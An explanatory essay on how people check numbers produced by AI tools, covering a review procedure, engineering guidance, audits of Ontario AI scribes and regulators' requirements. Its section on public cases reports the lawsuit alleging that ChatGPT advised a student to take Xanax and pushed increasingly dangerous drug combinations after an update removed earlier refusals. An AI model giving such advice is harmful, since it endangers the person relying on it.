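Many people don't check all the AI output they use. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and about three-quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Professionals report checking more, but not everything. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) report that 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who used AI for clinical documents every week said they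 verified an average of 70% of the outputs line by line. Thirty-six of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient, a category that includes wrong doses. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share verified may be below 70%.

### A review that can find a wrong number

The order in which a reviewer checks an answer matters. For the kidney patient in MedCalc-Bench, the model took his creatinine from the wrong visit and answered 60.6. A reviewer who starts from that answer can miss the error, because the formula and arithmetic are correct. If the reviewer first does the same calculation with the creatinine of 2.0 in the patient's emergency record, they will get 30.3 and see that the model's answer is twice as high.

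A sound review therefore has this order:

1. Before seeing the model's answer, the reviewer chooses the rule, takes the inputs from the source documents and calculates the number, or at least a good estimate of it.
2. The reviewer compares the two answers, using a permitted difference that someone set beforehand.
3. The reviewer traces each of the model's inputs to a page, row, date and unit, even if the answers agree.
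4. If the answers differ, the reviewer finds the first input or line where they part and settles it from the source.
5. The reviewer signs a record of the sources, the calculation and any correction.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has a similar sequence. Its first step is to establish the answer independently. The protocol also includes recomputing quantities from their inputs and using quotations to locate a discrepancy.

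The evidence for answering first is encouraging but mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. It also cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which teaching medical students a related technique, questioning their first impressions, did not reduce diagnostic errors. That trial concerned the students' own diagnoses, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewing a model's number.

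*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers fail on different cases. Suppose a model gets 5% of doses wrong. If the reviewer misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all doses are wrong and get through. If the same notes confuse both the reviewer and the model, and the reviewer misses 60% of the errors, that rises to 3%. A reviewer who works from the model's summary of the notes is likely to miss more of its errors, so the reviewer has to take the inputs from the original notes.

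An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. *Known Good, Known Bad* makes one known change to a verified reference. The same method works on a queue of real numbers, as long as someone removes the planted errors before anybody uses them. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10% of errors, by the same 3/n estimate as for false approvals.

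A full review of every figure in a 50-page report is impractical. A child's dose takes a minute to recalculate, and a mistake can kill, so every dose should get the full review. For a long financial document, a firm could recalculate the figures that decisions depend on, such as a price or a covenant ratio, and a random sample of the rest.

The signature records who is responsible for the work, but signing doesn't by itself catch errors. It is harder to sign without doing the calculation when reviewers must enter their own result than when they only tick a box marked "reviewed".

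### Who should do the calculation

*Calculation models*, guidance from the UK-based Institution of Structural Engineers, recommends treating a language model as an inexperienced junior engineer. The user should ask for one step at a time, such as the formula for the bending resistance of a beam, with the clause number and a definition of every symbol. The user should also tell the model not to do the calculation, because a person will do it. This seems to conflict with the advice to run the arithmetic in code. The person doing the calculation should have the design code open, since models often produce equations that aren't in it.

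The guidance gives the usual reason, that models predict text and make arithmetic slips. It supports this with ChatGPT's own account of its reliability, from June 2025, which is poor evidence for the same reason that Claude's account of how it adds was. Models do make arithmetic slips, but so do people, and even the paediatric nurses tested on dose calculations averaged only 93%, whereas a tested program makes no such slips. The advice accompanies the Institution's main guidance on engineering software, so it can't be an objection to software in general.

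There is still a good argument for having a person work through the problem. An engineer calculating the sag of the steel beam by hand has to decide how its ends are supported, and would then use the right formula and get about 3 mm. Someone who only reads the program's output of 0.61 mm never has to make that decision. Code that the model writes carries a further risk. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of well-known spreadsheet disasters, suggests that AI may reduce typing slips but can repeat a systematic error. It also notes that formulas are harder to inspect when users generate them without understanding them.

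The two approaches are compatible if each is used for a different task. Tested code produces the figure that goes on the drawing, and the engineer checks whether that figure is believable with a short hand calculation, using a formula they chose themselves. If no tested program exists for the problem, following the Institution's advice is safer.

The Institution is firmer about checking. It says engineers can't rely on language models as independent checkers, and that a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check the work and accept responsibility for it. Whoever used the model to produce the work remains responsible for its quality. For the two most demanding categories of check on UK road structures, the designers must record which model they used, and the checkers must avoid that model and any other tool built on it. This is harder than it sounds, because many companies' own tools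 are a commercial model under another name, and two such tools may miss the same errors.

### Cases that have reached the public

There are few public cases in which an AI system clearly gave someone a wrong quantity. In an early one, from February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot misstated figures from the clothing company Gap's quarterly results, though in a product demonstration rather than in advice to an investor. The correct figures were in a public document, so comparing the chatbot's figures with that document would have caught the errors.

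The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and write the notes. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had given every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had judged the notes. Twelve of the scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one test.

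The auditor's account of these tests includes no wrong doses, so this is not an established case of numerical fabrication. But a correct number can still be dangerous if the drug is wrong. Hydroxyzine, for itching and anxiety, and hydralazine, for high blood pressure, have similar names, and doctors prescribe both in 25 mg doses. If a scribe confused them, a range check on the dose would not catch the error.

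The scoring gave little weight to accuracy, which was worth 20 of the 530 points in the second stage (about 4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so one could score zero on it and still win approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20. Vendors also produced the notes themselves, out of the evaluators' sight, so one could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

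The tests used actors' conversations or similar simulations, so they show errors but can't show whether patients were harmed. The evaluation had no minimum accuracy score, but Supply Ontario has said it will set minimum thresholds when it evaluates AI systems in future. It rejected the advice to give accuracy more weight. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario says it will look into whether future systems can require this confirmation.

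Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objects that the audit describes systems from 2024. That is fair, and current scribes may be much better. He also objects that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. This safeguard depends on the review working, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed most of the faulty drafts.

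No court has yet decided the most serious case. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an overdose in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. The ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports their claim that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement. The complaint also alleges that over time the chatbot pushed "increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the exchanges took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, and that it has continued to strengthen the model's responses in such situations.

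The death is a fact, but the court must determine its cause. Neither article gives a specific dose, so the claim about amounts can't be compared with any limit. The main allegation concerns a combination of drugs, and checking each drug against its own maximum would not catch a dangerous combination. The allegedly missing control was refusing to answer and directing him to a person who could help. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but an updated model began answering them in 2024. If that is right, an update removed the control, which is a reason to repeat refusal tests on every new version.

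In finance, the claims of harm are broad and hard to verify. Accountancy Age's *AI ‘slop’ in the books* (2026) describes a survey of 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers, in which half of firms said clients had lost money by relying on tax and financial advice from tools like ChatGPT. The survey doesn't separate wrong figures from wrong rules, and the company behind it, Dext, sells accounting software.

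### Why the record is so short

The cases that become public tend to be those in which an outsider can see that something is false. In June 2026, the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI after several organisations denied its claims about them, including the bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service and Transport for London (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The detection company GPTZero attributed the errors to AI hallucination. The disputed claims were about how these organisations used AI, not quantities, and UBS could object because it knew its own practices. When a profit margin is given as 10% instead of 8%, often nobody outside the firm can notice the error.

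Hardly any of the errors that people catch will appear in a public record, because they don't become incidents. Accountancy Age's *AI isn’t replacing accountants… it’s creating more work* (2026) reports that two-fifths of accountants spend between four and ten hours a week correcting mistakes made by public AI tools.

Other errors get through without anyone knowing. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of surveyed finance professionals believed an AI error had reached a client or decision-maker in the past year. These are suspicions rather than counted errors, and many respondents chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* provides firmer evidence, with 26% of executives saying internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. Macabacus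 and Workiva, which ran these two surveys, both sell software to finance teams, and neither result shows how many of the errors were numerical.

The harm from a wrong dose can be hard to tell from the effects of the illness. If a patient with failing kidneys gets too little of an antibiotic and dies of the infection, the death may look like the expected course of the disease. Nobody will investigate the model's role unless the record shows where the dose came from.

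None of the cases above comes from engineering. A wrong tolerance is often discovered in the workshop, when the parts don't fit and have to be remade. More serious mistakes may be reported to confidential schemes such as CROSS, which collects safety reports about structures and is a good place to start looking for an engineering case. The lack of a famous case is weak evidence of safety. We also can't calculate an error rate from the known incidents, because nobody counts how many numbers models supply.

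### What regulators ask of reviewers

Rules in both finance and medicine require human judgement but give little guidance on how to review a model's number. In the United States, auditors of listed companies work under standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Accounting Today's opinion article *The AI revolution in accounting is real* argues that an AI system working alone can't satisfy two of them, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 1000 on the auditor's general responsibilities. It also reports that the board's acting chair warned in December 2025 that relying too much on AI threatens the scepticism an audit depends on. The standards apply to auditors, so they don't cover an analyst who sends a client a forecast.

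The Scottish accountants' institute, ICAS (2026), stresses human oversight and reports that 72% of accounting professionals fear AI errors or wrong decisions. *AI content review is crucial*, in the accountancy body ACCA's AB Magazine, says that traditional reviews fail to catch AI mistakes and calls for more rigorous ones.

The World Health Organization holds that final decisions in medicine should remain with humans. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the European Union's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and makes continuing human oversight a condition of using it. In April 2025, England's health service told its organisations to use only AI scribes registered as medical devices, but this rule does not cover the person who reads the notes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* observes that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for oversight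 but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it works.

The European rules also leave a large gap. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not govern clinicians' informal use of consumer chatbots, which is left to data protection law, professional standards and each hospital's policy. Of the 56 regular users at the Romanian hospital, 50 used ChatGPT.
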